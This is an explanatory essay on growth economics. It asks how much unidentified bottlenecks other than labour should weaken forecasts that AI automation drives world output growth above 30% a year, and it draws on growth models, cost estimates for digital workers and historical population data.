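# How far unknown bottlenecks should lower confidence in forecasts of explosive growth from AI

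## The growth forecast and the assumption it rests on

In the economics of AI, explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP) grows by at least 30% a year. GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. The prediction that AI could cause such growth comes from the models economists use to explain the slow, steady growth of the last century, with the added assumption that machines can do the work people do now. The credibility of the prediction depends largely on whether labour is the only thing keeping growth slow today.

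### What 30% a year would mean

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Some of that growth comes from a growing population and from poorer countries catching up. Growth is slower and steady in the frontier economies, which have the highest incomes and the most advanced technology. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) estimates that income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for the past 150 years.

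The fastest sustained growth of any large economy falls well short of the explosive threshold. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, a figure that Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses as a benchmark. Even deliberately extreme scenarios for the next few years stop lower. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model a case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth in that case reaches 15% a year. Compounding widens the gaps between these rates:

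| Growth per year | Example | Time to double | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US income per person since about 1870 | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3.1% | World output, 2026 forecast | 23 years | 1.4 |
| 9.5% | China, 1979–2018 | 7.6 years | 2.5 |
| 15% | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 5 years | 4 |
| 30% | Threshold of explosive growth | 2.6 years | 14 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to first estimate how much richer the world will be in fifteen years, then work out the growth rate. Twice as rich implies growth of 4.7% a year, and ten times as rich implies 16.6%. Growth of 30% a year would make the world about fifty times as rich. They suspect that most people would name much lower rates if asked this way.

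The usual reply is that growth has jumped before. Growth in British income per person rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 to about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. Clancy (2026) argues in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* that the comparison is misleading, because single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common in Britain when the Industrial Revolution began and are much rarer now. Relative to normal year-to-year variation, an equally large acceleration today would raise frontier growth to only about 2.8% a year.

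Definitions of explosive growth differ in how fast growth must be and how long it must last. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, requires only a single year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes a rebound from a crash. *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, uses a stricter standard, under which growth must be at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade. Clancy calculated that even 20% annual growth per person over a decade would amount to about ninety years of progress at the normal pace.

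### Why labour sets the pace

In growth models, output depends on a few broad inputs. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment, labour is the work people do, and technology is the stock of ideas that determines how much the other two can produce. Economists call an input accumulable if its stock rises when there is more output to invest in it. Capital is accumulable because a richer economy can build more factories, which increase output further.

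On its own, that loop slows down. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making good laptops. At first the laptops make people more productive, but eventually everyone who can use one has one, and the next million add nothing. Capital needs workers to use it, and spending more money does not produce more workers the way it produces more laptops.

Technology differs from both because ideas are non-rival, as the economist Paul Romer explained in 1990. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In Jones's example, giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet has to be written only once. Copying the whole economy, including every factory with its machines and staff, would therefore double output without anyone having to invent anything again. If the doubled population also includes twice as many inventors,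 technology improves too, and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is the source of the accelerating growth in the forecast.

Growth is held back because ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Jones builds this into a semi-endogenous growth model. Research improves technology, but each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population they come from. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because research within the model determines technology, while population growth is taken as given.

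The claim is about the long run, and recent growth does not show it directly. Jones attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people in research. None of these can keep increasing forever. Once those gains run out, population is the remaining limit in the model.

For most of history, population was accumulable. More output meant more food, so more children survived, and the larger population produced more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson credits this loop with much of the acceleration in world growth over the last ten thousand years. It ended around 1880 with the demographic transition, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated but did not increase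 their number, and frontier growth settled at a steady 2%.

The demographic transition is also still under way. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility may fall below the replacement level for the first time in 2026, and that population will peak at nine billion in 2056, about three decades earlier than the United Nations projects. In a semi-endogenous model, income per person eventually stops growing if population does, unless something other than people takes over research.

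AI could restart the old loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. Suppose machines can do any task a human worker can, and more cheaply. Total labour is then human labour plus machine labour, and investment can increase the machine part without waiting for children to grow up. More output pays for more AI workers, who produce both goods and ideas, and the ideas raise output. Davidson points out that this is the old loop with machines in place of children, and that growth accelerated the last time such a loop operated.

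An AI workforce can also grow without new hardware. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many workers, the labour force doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this point to AI research, modelling such efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor". Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed number of researchers, whether machine or human, cannot sustain exponential progress.

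Sceptics mostly accept this reasoning in theory. Moll and Imas, who consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years, write that nothing in standard growth theory limits growth to single digits, and that a textbook model will produce explosive growth once automation removes labour as the bottleneck. In this literature, a bottleneck is an input or task whose slow growth holds back total output however fast the others grow. They dispute the model's assumptions, including the assumption that no scarce physical input limits growth.

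### The doubt

Epoch AI published Erdil and Besiroglu's review and summarised it in *Explosive Growth from AI*. The summary states the premise that labour is probably the only important input that the economy cannot readily expand as it grows. If so, automating labour would let every important input expand together.

In the same summary, Epoch AI states the objection in one sentence that covers two different situations. Present growth rates may already reflect bottlenecks other than the supply of labour, or new bottlenecks may appear shortly after AI replaces workers.

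An existing bottleneck is one that has limited growth alongside labour all along. Suppose that progress depends on physical experiments that take years, however many researchers are waiting for the results. The past century might then have looked much as it did, with steady growth and a slowly rising number of researchers, and an economist with data only on capital, labour and technology could easily have attributed the whole limit to labour. A billion AI researchers would relieve the shortage of researchers, but the experiments would take just as long, and growth would fall short of the model's prediction from the beginning.

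In the case of a new bottleneck, the model is right about the past and the first years of automation, when growth speeds up. Then some input that is plentiful at today's scale becomes scarce when the economy is five or ten times larger, and this limits growth. Present prices may show no sign of the problem because the input is not yet scarce.

The model cannot show which of these is true, if either is, because it contains only the inputs that economists chose to include. Leaving out a minor input does no harm while that input stays minor. In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy argued that economists try to pick simplifications that don't determine the answer, but the further they take a model from the conditions it was built to explain, the less sure they can be that every simplification is still harmless. Growth at ten times the normal rate is far from those conditions. This argument is a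 reason to be less certain of the forecast, but it doesn't show how large the error would be, and an unexamined simplification could also have made the forecast too low.

Earlier researchers had not examined bottlenecks thoroughly. Davidson's study lists possible ones such as regulation, the extraction and transport of materials, physical experiments, the time people need to adjust to new technology, and "other unanticipated bottlenecks". He weighs these against several counterarguments, including that the incentive to remove any obstacle to growth would be enormous and that it would be enough for a single country to succeed. He calls the arguments on both sides inconclusive and speculative. He judges it less likely than not that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but says he has spent "very little time thinking about this issue".

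That remark is unusually frank and should affect how much weight his judgement carries. The study covers the mechanism of acceleration in great detail, which can make its conclusion look better supported than its least examined step allows. A quick judgement may still be correct. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu went further and estimated how much growth the supplies of land and energy would allow. But in its summary, Epoch AI still lists physical bottlenecks beyond labour and capital among the open questions, and notes that growth might meet a limit "we did not consider".

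### Three claims about limits

Arguments about bottlenecks often conflate three claims: that a limit must eventually constrain growth, that a limit will constrain growth before it reaches 30% a year, and that a limit will end explosive growth soon after it starts. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

Both sides agree that resource constraints must eventually stop output from growing. Erdil and Besiroglu say the question is whether they will do so soon enough to prevent explosive growth. The Earth's finite size implies a ceiling on output but doesn't show how high it is. If the ceiling were a hundred times present output, an economy growing at 30% a year would take over seventeen years to reach it, and would have met any of the definitions above long before then. If it were a thousand times present output, the economy would take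 about twenty-six years. Both periods are short by historical standards, but they are long enough for explosive growth to happen.

The claim that a limit binds before growth reaches 30% a year is about speed, so the total quantity of a resource may hardly matter. Suppose production needs an input in fixed proportion, and suppliers can increase its supply by no more than 10% a year, perhaps because mines take a long time to open. Output then cannot grow faster than 10% a year for long, even if the ground holds enough for an economy a thousand times the size. In practice, producers economise on scarce inputs, which loosens the cap, but they would have to get about 18% more output from each unit of the input every year for output to grow by 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for an outcome of this kind, in which full automation speeds up growth but not to 30%. If growth reached only 12% a year,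 output would still triple in a decade, but the forecast of explosive growth would be wrong.

The definition of explosive growth determines whether a limit that ends it early makes the forecast wrong. Epoch AI raises the possibility that an AI-driven acceleration could stop almost immediately, since earlier ones, such as that of the agricultural revolution, probably didn't last very long either. If world output grew 30% a year for six years, increasing nearly fivefold, and growth then fell to 3%, the forecast would have come true in the first year by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition but failed by the one in the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, which requires a decade of such growth. A forecaster therefore has to account fully for a bottleneck in the seventh year under the ten-year standard, but can disregard it under the one-year standard.

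## Why replacing labour makes growth accelerate in the model

In the standard model, whether automation makes growth accelerate depends on the sum of two numbers. One measures how much output rises when the economy has more of everything investment can buy. The other measures how much technology improves when people or machines do more research. Growth speeds up if the sum is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With rough published estimates, the sum is about 0.65 for an economy that still needs human workers and 1.32 for one where machines can replace them.

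### The two equations

Erdil and Besiroglu start from an equation for output:

Y = A·K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of all physical inputs that can be accumulated. Today K consists of machines and buildings, and after full automation it also includes AI workers. The exponent β measures returns to scale. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, and if β is 0.5, doubling K raises output by only 41%. A multiplies everything else because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one use of an idea doesn't prevent another.

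Their other equation gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

Here I is research effort and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much faster technology advances when effort rises, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It has a minus sign, so the same effort produces slower growth as technology advances.

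In the long run, only the ratio λ/φ matters. If research effort grows by 1% a year, technology can grow steadily only when the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when technology grows by λ/φ per cent a year. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 from a 2020 study of US research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling technology takes nearly nine times as much research effort.

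Other works define φ differently. Erdil and Besiroglu use it in an equation for the percentage increase in technology, while Davidson uses it in an equation for the absolute increase. Trammell and Korinek (2023) use it the same way as Davidson in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models. Davidson's φ is therefore 1 minus Erdil and Besiroglu's. Davidson reports the estimate from Bloom and colleagues as −2.1, which becomes 3.1 in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. With λ set to 1, r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

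### The threshold

Suppose the stock of machines and the amount of research have both been growing by 3% a year. Technology then grows by r × 3% and the machines contribute another β × 3%, so output grows by (r + β) × 3%. If people keep reinvesting the same share of output in machines and research, both inputs then grow at this new rate. If r + β is 1.32, growth rises from 3% to 4.0%, then 5.2%, and keeps rising. If it is 0.65, growth falls to 2.0%, then 1.3%, and approaches zero. Growth stays constant only if the sum is exactly 1.

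In the equations, this happens continuously rather than in separate rounds, but the condition is the same. Erdil and Besiroglu prove it in an appendix, and Trammell and Korinek give a different proof.

Income shares give a rough value for β. In a competitive economy with this kind of production function, an input's exponent equals its share of total income. Capital earns about a third and labour most of the rest.

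| What investment can increase | β | r + β | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and buildings only | 0.33 | 0.65 | Fades unless the workforce grows |
| Threshold case | 0.68 | 1.00 | Steady |
| Everything except a fixed factor earning 10% of income | 0.90 | 1.22 | Accelerates |
| Every physical input | 1.00 | 1.32 | Accelerates |

The case with only machines and buildings is roughly today's economy, and 0.65 is, if anything, too high for it. That figure is based on the assumption that research increases in proportion to spending on it, but money cannot quickly create more researchers. Growth continues today because the number of researchers keeps rising.

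A fixed factor is an input that investment cannot increase, such as land. Since the threshold is 0.68, fixed factors could earn up to 32% of all income before growth stopped accelerating. Labour is the only fixed factor that earns that much now, which is why automating it matters so much in the model. However, today's income shares are a safe guide only if other inputs can readily replace the fixed one. If they cannot, a scarce input's share of income can rise as the economy grows.

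The value β = 1 comes from the argument that copying the whole economy would double output. But a complete copy must also duplicate land, ore and any other inputs that no one can make more of. The argument therefore gives returns to scale of 1 for all physical inputs together, while the model needs a value for only those that can be accumulated. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this gap and say that no argument from first principles can close it. They give the example of an economy that has come to need empty space, where the speed of light may limit how fast it gains access to more, however much it invests.

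The result, including the 0.68 threshold, also depends on the standard assumption that technology multiplies all output. In a more general version of their model, Erdil and Besiroglu treat technology as one more input that has to keep pace with the others. They can then guarantee acceleration only if r is above 0.5, which is higher than the estimate of 0.32. They consider this version too general, since Bloom and colleagues measured r in a model where technology is a multiplier.

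### How fast growth accelerates

The threshold for growth to accelerate at all is 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as the threshold for explosive growth, but growth can accelerate for a long time before it reaches 30% a year.

The model's equations also imply how fast growth accelerates. With β at 1 and φ at 3.1, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.24. For growth to rise from 3% to 30%, output would have to increase more than ten thousandfold, which would take about 120 years. If automation immediately raised growth to 10%, reaching 30% would take a little under thirty years, and output would grow more than sixtyfold in that time.

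Increasing returns alone are therefore a weak basis for expecting explosive growth this century. They also leave much room for bottlenecks, because the economy must expand ten thousandfold before growth reaches 30%, and it could run short of many things along the way. The forecast depends on a large jump in growth soon after automation, which in turn depends on how cheaply firms can add machine workers.

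### Growth from adding workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's second route to explosive growth assumes no technical progress at all. Output is

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

where A is now constant, K is ordinary capital, and L counts human and digital workers together. People save a share s of output. Firms spend 70% of the savings on digital workers and 30% on other capital, which is the split that makes growth fastest. If adding a digital worker costs c dollars, long-run growth is about 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7. The constant comes from the size of the US economy, workforce and capital stock in 2019.

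The estimated cost is about $15,000 per worker, based on the price of the H100, the leading data-centre chip in 2023, and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, growth in the model reaches 30% a year with a saving rate of 20%. Western countries have saved at that rate in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved at much higher rates.

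The answer changes a great deal with the cost:

| Assumption | Cost per worker | Growth with 20% saving, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate of the brain's computation | $150,000 | 6% |
| Central estimate plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
| Central estimate | $15,000 | 30% |
| Central estimate, hardware ten times cheaper | $1,500 | 150% |

Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robots, although they note that a state-of-the-art industrial robot costs around $100,000. Many jobs don't need a robot, but few economies could run on those jobs alone. They also assume that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. It could turn out to be much less efficient. They point out that it could also be more efficient, since nothing suggests that evolution found the best design.

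A more basic problem with the $15,000 figure is that it covers only about one year of a worker's computation, while the growth equation should use the cost of adding a worker for the chip's whole life. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy, and runs for three years at about 1.6 times the speed of a brain. That is roughly $12,500 per worker per year, close to their rounded estimate. The full three years cost about $37,500 per worker, and at that price a 20% saving rate gives growth of about 16%.

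Chips also wear out or become obsolete. The main calculation treats depreciation as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with chips that last three years. If all capital lost 30% of its value each year, a 20% saving rate would produce almost no growth even at $15,000 per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu reply in a footnote that a 40% saving rate would bring growth back to 30%, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

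Falling hardware prices could more than offset the higher cost and heavy depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which the price of computation halves every two and a half years. If this continued for ten years, computation would be sixteen times cheaper and the growth term in the equation would be about seven times larger. Growth would then be well above 30%, even after accounting for both problems. The calculation is therefore weak evidence for explosive growth from AI running on 2023 hardware, but stronger evidence for it from AI that arrives after another decade of falling prices.

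The model still takes the price of computation as given. If every firm tried to buy digital workers at once, chip prices would rise unless manufacturers could expand just as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States. They do test a delay before investment takes effect, and find that growth falls slightly. In their equations, an average delay of two years lowers growth from 30% to about 21%, which is below the explosive threshold.

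Erdil and Besiroglu take one further objection more seriously. Twice as many people can produce twice as much without anyone becoming richer, but adding AI workers raises world output only if the same number of humans consume more, which may be difficult without new products. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but answer that bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest residents of their own country would multiply output in most countries and require no new technology.

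Even a small fixed factor would also slow growth over time on this route. Suppose land earns 10% of income and technology does not improve. Growth that starts at 30% falls to about 24% once the stock of machines and AI workers has grown tenfold, and to about 19% after a hundredfold increase. Technical progress can offset that decline. The strongest case for explosive growth therefore combines the two mechanisms. Cheap AI workers make growth fast at first, and increasing returns stop a modest fixed factor from slowing it.

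### Infinite output

When returns to accumulable inputs are increasing, output in the equations becomes infinite on a definite date. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, gave an example in which 20% more capital raises output by slightly more than 21%, a departure from constant returns so small that statisticians might never detect it. If people save a tenth of their income, a country like France or Germany then reaches infinite output in about 200 years. Solow distinguished this from the weaker claim that output will eventually pass any bound. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, with a sum of 1.32 and growth starting at 3%, output becomes infinite in about 140 years.

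Nobody defends the model's prediction that output becomes infinite. Davidson answers that scientific models often hold only within a certain range, as Newton's mechanics holds only for objects moving much slower than light. The loop from output to capital to technology would stop once the economy was using its physical resources as well as possible. The forecast does not depend on the model holding until output becomes infinite, since growth passes 30% about sixteen years earlier. Trammell and Korinek distinguish explosions in which output becomes infinite on a definite date from those in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite. With digital workers and no technical progress, growth settles at a constant rate.

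This is a good answer to Solow's complaint, because the earlier part of the curve can be accurate even if the endpoint is absurd. But it is no reason to think that growth can exceed 30% before reaching a limit.

### The knife-edge charge

Samuel Hammond raises a different objection in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He argues that the forecasts follow trivially from a "knife-edge" in the model, meaning a condition that must hold exactly. In the simplest version, output is proportional to capital. Growth eventually fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1, but output accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above 1. A forecast that depended on so small a difference would deserve little trust.

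However, steady growth requires r + β to equal exactly 1, while acceleration requires only that the sum exceed 1, and 1.32 is well above 1. Solow was himself criticising models that need exactly constant returns to capital when he wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect that kind of luck. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, proved more generally that any model built to produce a growth pattern chosen in advance, including steady exponential growth, must contain at least one condition that has to hold exactly.

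Davidson concludes that the steady growth of the past century is the pattern that needs a special explanation. The best one he finds is the semi-endogenous model, in which growth was steady only because the number of researchers happened to grow at a roughly constant rate.

Growiec also proved that in any model of unbounded growth, including the accelerating one, an arbitrarily small change to a suitably chosen parameter can make growth level off or explode. These equations are therefore unreliable over an unlimited future. This matters less for a forecast that covers a few decades, because a very small change usually takes a long time to have a visible effect.

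Hammond's other doubts are about the numbers and do not depend on the knife-edge. He expects r, the returns to research, to drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If every physical input can be accumulated, growth still accelerates for any r above zero, but very slowly when r is low. If a fixed factor earns 10% of income, r has to stay above 0.10 for growth to accelerate. But Davidson reports estimates for computer hardware and machine-learning software that correspond to an r of about 5 or more. Those two fields determine the cost of AI workers, so the average r for the whole economy may understate how quickly that cost can fall.

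Hammond also questions whether increasing returns in one firm carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits may keep getting better at making pizza, but eventually customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza are of little use in making them. In some growth models, new products spread research so thinly that they completely cancel out the increasing returns. Davidson examined the most developed model of this type and found two odd implications. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. He still gave the model some weight because it shows how market incentives might hold growth steady, and the question remains unsettled.

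Qatar is the most relevant of Hammond's examples for bottlenecks. Its supply of migrant workers is nearly unlimited, so each additional worker adds very little. This would not happen in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, because machines, buildings and technology would all grow along with the workforce. In Qatar, something else evidently did not grow as fast as the workforce. If the same were true of a world full of AI workers, Hammond would be right, whatever the value of r.

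### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, the case for explosive growth is as follows:

1. AI systems can do every task, in production and in research, for which the economy now needs people.
2. Firms can add these systems cheaply, and people save enough to pay for them, so growth jumps soon after automation.
3. Doubling all physical inputs together doubles output.
4. All important physical inputs are accumulable, or accumulable inputs can replace them. **An unidentified bottleneck would make this premise false.**
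5. From 3 and 4, β is close to 1, and certainly above 0.68.
6. Research continues to improve technology, with an r not far below 0.32.
7. From 5 and 6, r + β is greater than 1, so growth accelerates.
8. These conditions last until growth reaches 30% a year.
9. Therefore AI causes explosive growth.

An unidentified bottleneck is a limit on growth that no current model or list of candidates includes. Finding another fixed input would not be enough to refute the argument, because growth in the model can still accelerate when a fixed input earns a modest share of income. The input would have to be important enough, or hard enough to replace, to reduce β below 0.68 or to slow growth before it reached 30%.

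Economists can check the fourth premise for any input they can name by asking whether more investment would increase its supply and what could replace it. For inputs nobody has thought of, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how growth behaved in the past when labour was accumulable.

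## Whether history shows that labour is the only limit

The semi-endogenous account fits the broad outline of economic history. The world's growth rate rose over thousands of years while extra output led to extra people. That link broke around 1880, and growth per person in the frontier economies has been roughly steady since. Erdil and Besiroglu see this fit as a reason to take the forecast of explosive growth seriously.

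The historical evidence that labour is the only limit on growth is weaker than it looks. The early figures are poor, and other theories fit them too. More importantly, every modern economy has been short of workers, so we cannot tell from any of them what would limit growth if workers were plentiful.

### Acceleration before 1880

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) builds a simple version of the account from two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so technology improves faster in a larger population. The second is that technology limits how many people the land can feed, so improvements lead to more people rather than higher incomes. Together these imply that the population's percentage growth rate should be proportional to its size.

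Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back to one million BC. The table uses some of those estimates. The last column is the growth rate divided by the population. If the prediction were exact, that number would be the same in every row.

| Period | Population at start | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
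| 5000–4000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750–1800 | 720 million | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The prediction fits the data well between 1500 and 1960, when population grew sevenfold and its growth rate rose eightfold. It fits poorly before 1500, because the ratio of growth rate to population varies more than twentyfold in the table's older rows, and population grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in any of the four millennia before it.

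Kremer acknowledges that some of that variation may be error in the estimates. For the period around 10,000 BC, Kremer had to take the population from one source and the preceding growth rate from another. Growth was clearly far slower in antiquity than it is now, but errors could hide the shape of the rise. The feedback between people and ideas implies that growth accelerated gradually over thousands of years. Davidson thinks the figures are uncertain enough that growth may instead have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600.

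Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a similar model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In this model the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, B, so growth accelerates as output rises if B is above zero. The full series gives a B of 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Extrapolated, the curve reaches 30% growth in 2043.

That date depends heavily on which years go into the calculation. When Davidson used only data up to 1600, B fell to 0.18 and the date moved to 2951. With only data from 1800 onwards, B was 0.03 and the date was 2213. Starting the pre-1600 series in 5000 BC instead of 10,000 BC raised B from 0.18 to 0.50. All these fits show acceleration, but its strength varies widely among them.

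The smooth curve also misses the two best-documented changes in growth. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts, and since 1990 it has been well below the central forecast. The model's central estimate of growth for 2020 was about 7%, roughly twice the actual trend.

In the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman questioned whether sophisticated statistics reveal more than "hand-wavy verbal debate" when the historical data are so poor. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, whose author finds the accelerating pattern plausible, calls its fit to the data reasonable "though ambiguous".

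### Five isolated regions

Kremer's other test uses five regions that rising seas separated about 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last Ice Age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. It does not depend on ancient growth rates. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer calling the separation a "natural experiment". People in all five regions began as hunter-gatherers, and each region then had to make its own inventions.

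By 1500 the regions' technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The Old World was the most advanced. Kremer, quoted in Collins's *More people, more ideas*, describes the rest. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were still hunter-gatherers, but they had boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles, which Tasmanians lacked. The people of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

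Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely if population had no effect. But the regions also differed in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, and this alone might explain why Australians did not take up farming earlier. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* attributes part of the divergence to isolation. The smallest populations were also among the most isolated, so five cases are not enough to separate the effects of population and isolation.

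Even at face value, the comparison supports only one step in the argument, that more people come up with more ideas. It provides little evidence about whether every other input could keep up with a workforce that doubled every few years.

### Steady growth since 1880

The modern evidence is much better. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimate of the returns to research appears in the growth equations above, compared research effort with progress in the United States. Jones reports that research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. This is strong evidence against earlier growth models, which implied that constant research produces constant growth and that more research produces faster growth. It is also what the semi-endogenous model predicts if ideas get harder to find.

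The comparison measures how much effort progress takes but does not explain why that amount keeps rising. Researchers may have made the easy discoveries first, or research may also need some other input that statisticians do not record and that has grown more slowly than research effort. Under either explanation, research effort rises while growth stays flat.

AI's effect on growth depends on whether it increases only measured research effort or unmeasured inputs too. Suppose that effort and one unmeasured input matter equally in research, and that the unmeasured input has grown half as fast as effort. An estimate that ignored the unmeasured input would still put returns to research at 0.32, but the return to extra effort alone would be only about 0.21, and the return to expanding both inputs together would be about 0.43. If AI increased only effort, growth could still accelerate, but not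 if fixed factors earned more than 21% of income, compared with 32% on the usual estimate. If AI increased both inputs, the usual estimate would be too pessimistic.

Kremer raised a similar possibility in 1993, in a footnote listing possible reasons why productivity growth had not risen since the war. One was that other inputs, which unlike ideas are rival, had replaced invention as the main constraint on growth. If this is right, a second bottleneck has already limited growth for decades.

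The timing of the change is better evidence for the population account. Growth in the frontier economies stopped accelerating at around the time families began to have fewer children. Davidson considers whether the real cause was that ideas became much harder to find at about the same time. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate. The fall in fertility would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. Davidson concludes that fertility was probably the decisive factor.

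This is a good answer to the question he asked. But the models contain only capital, labour, technology and sometimes land, so they could only explain the change by one of these.

Growth in any single decade is a poor guide to the long-run link between growth and population. US growth stayed near 2% after 1950 while population growth slowed, because of the other sources of growth that Jones identifies, such as longer schooling. Jones's framework can accommodate this, since those sources all increased the amount or quality of human effort. But this flexibility leaves the theory with few sharp predictions about recent data. Davidson himself says high-quality evidence for or against growth theories is very hard to find.

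Comparing countries doesn't help much either. On a simple reading of the theory, populous countries should grow fastest, but they don't. Kremer and Jones both reply that ideas cross borders. Kremer points out that Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses technology from all over the world. The reply is reasonable, but it means that economists can properly test the theory only on the world as a whole, which gives them a single case.

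Erdil and Besiroglu also note that, in the semi-endogenous model, long-run output should grow at a rate close to that of population, so the highest sustained rate should be around 3% a year, as it has been. This supports the theory, but many theories could be adjusted to produce a similar figure.

### Other explanations of the same history

The main alternative to gradual acceleration is a single large change in the growth rate. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy for most of history before the twentieth century. By Davidson's account, Garfinkel found very little evidence of smooth acceleration before industrialisation. Garfinkel suggests that the growth rate may have risen once, in a slow transition between about 1500 and 1900.

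Roodman objected in the discussion that this standard is too strict. Strict proportionality requires a B of 1, but growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, so evidence that B is below 1 doesn't rule out acceleration. Roodman also accepted that growth may have risen in episodes, and said his own model had failed to explain the jump around 1820 as random variation.

The step-change view makes explosive growth harder to predict but does not rule it out. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if history is a series of distinct "growth modes", growth in the present mode may be slower than a smoothly accelerating curve would suggest, but a much faster mode may follow. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed this reading in 2000, tentatively predicted a new mode by 2100 in which output doubles every two weeks or less. Davidson doubts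 that anyone can find a reliable pattern in so few examples.

Garfinkel described another possibility, more relevant to bottlenecks, in which growth in each earlier era was irregular but had a rough upper limit. Garfinkel considers this the most likely alternative to smooth acceleration. If it is right, an AI economy might have a higher limit than today's economy, but no one could calculate that limit from the earlier ones.

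Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson instead regard institutions such as property rights, courts and limits on rulers as the deeper cause of growth, because they determine whether people gain from investing and inventing. Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most of the differences in research output between countries or over short periods. The long-run link between population and ideas still holds as long as institutions do not systematically worsen as population grows.

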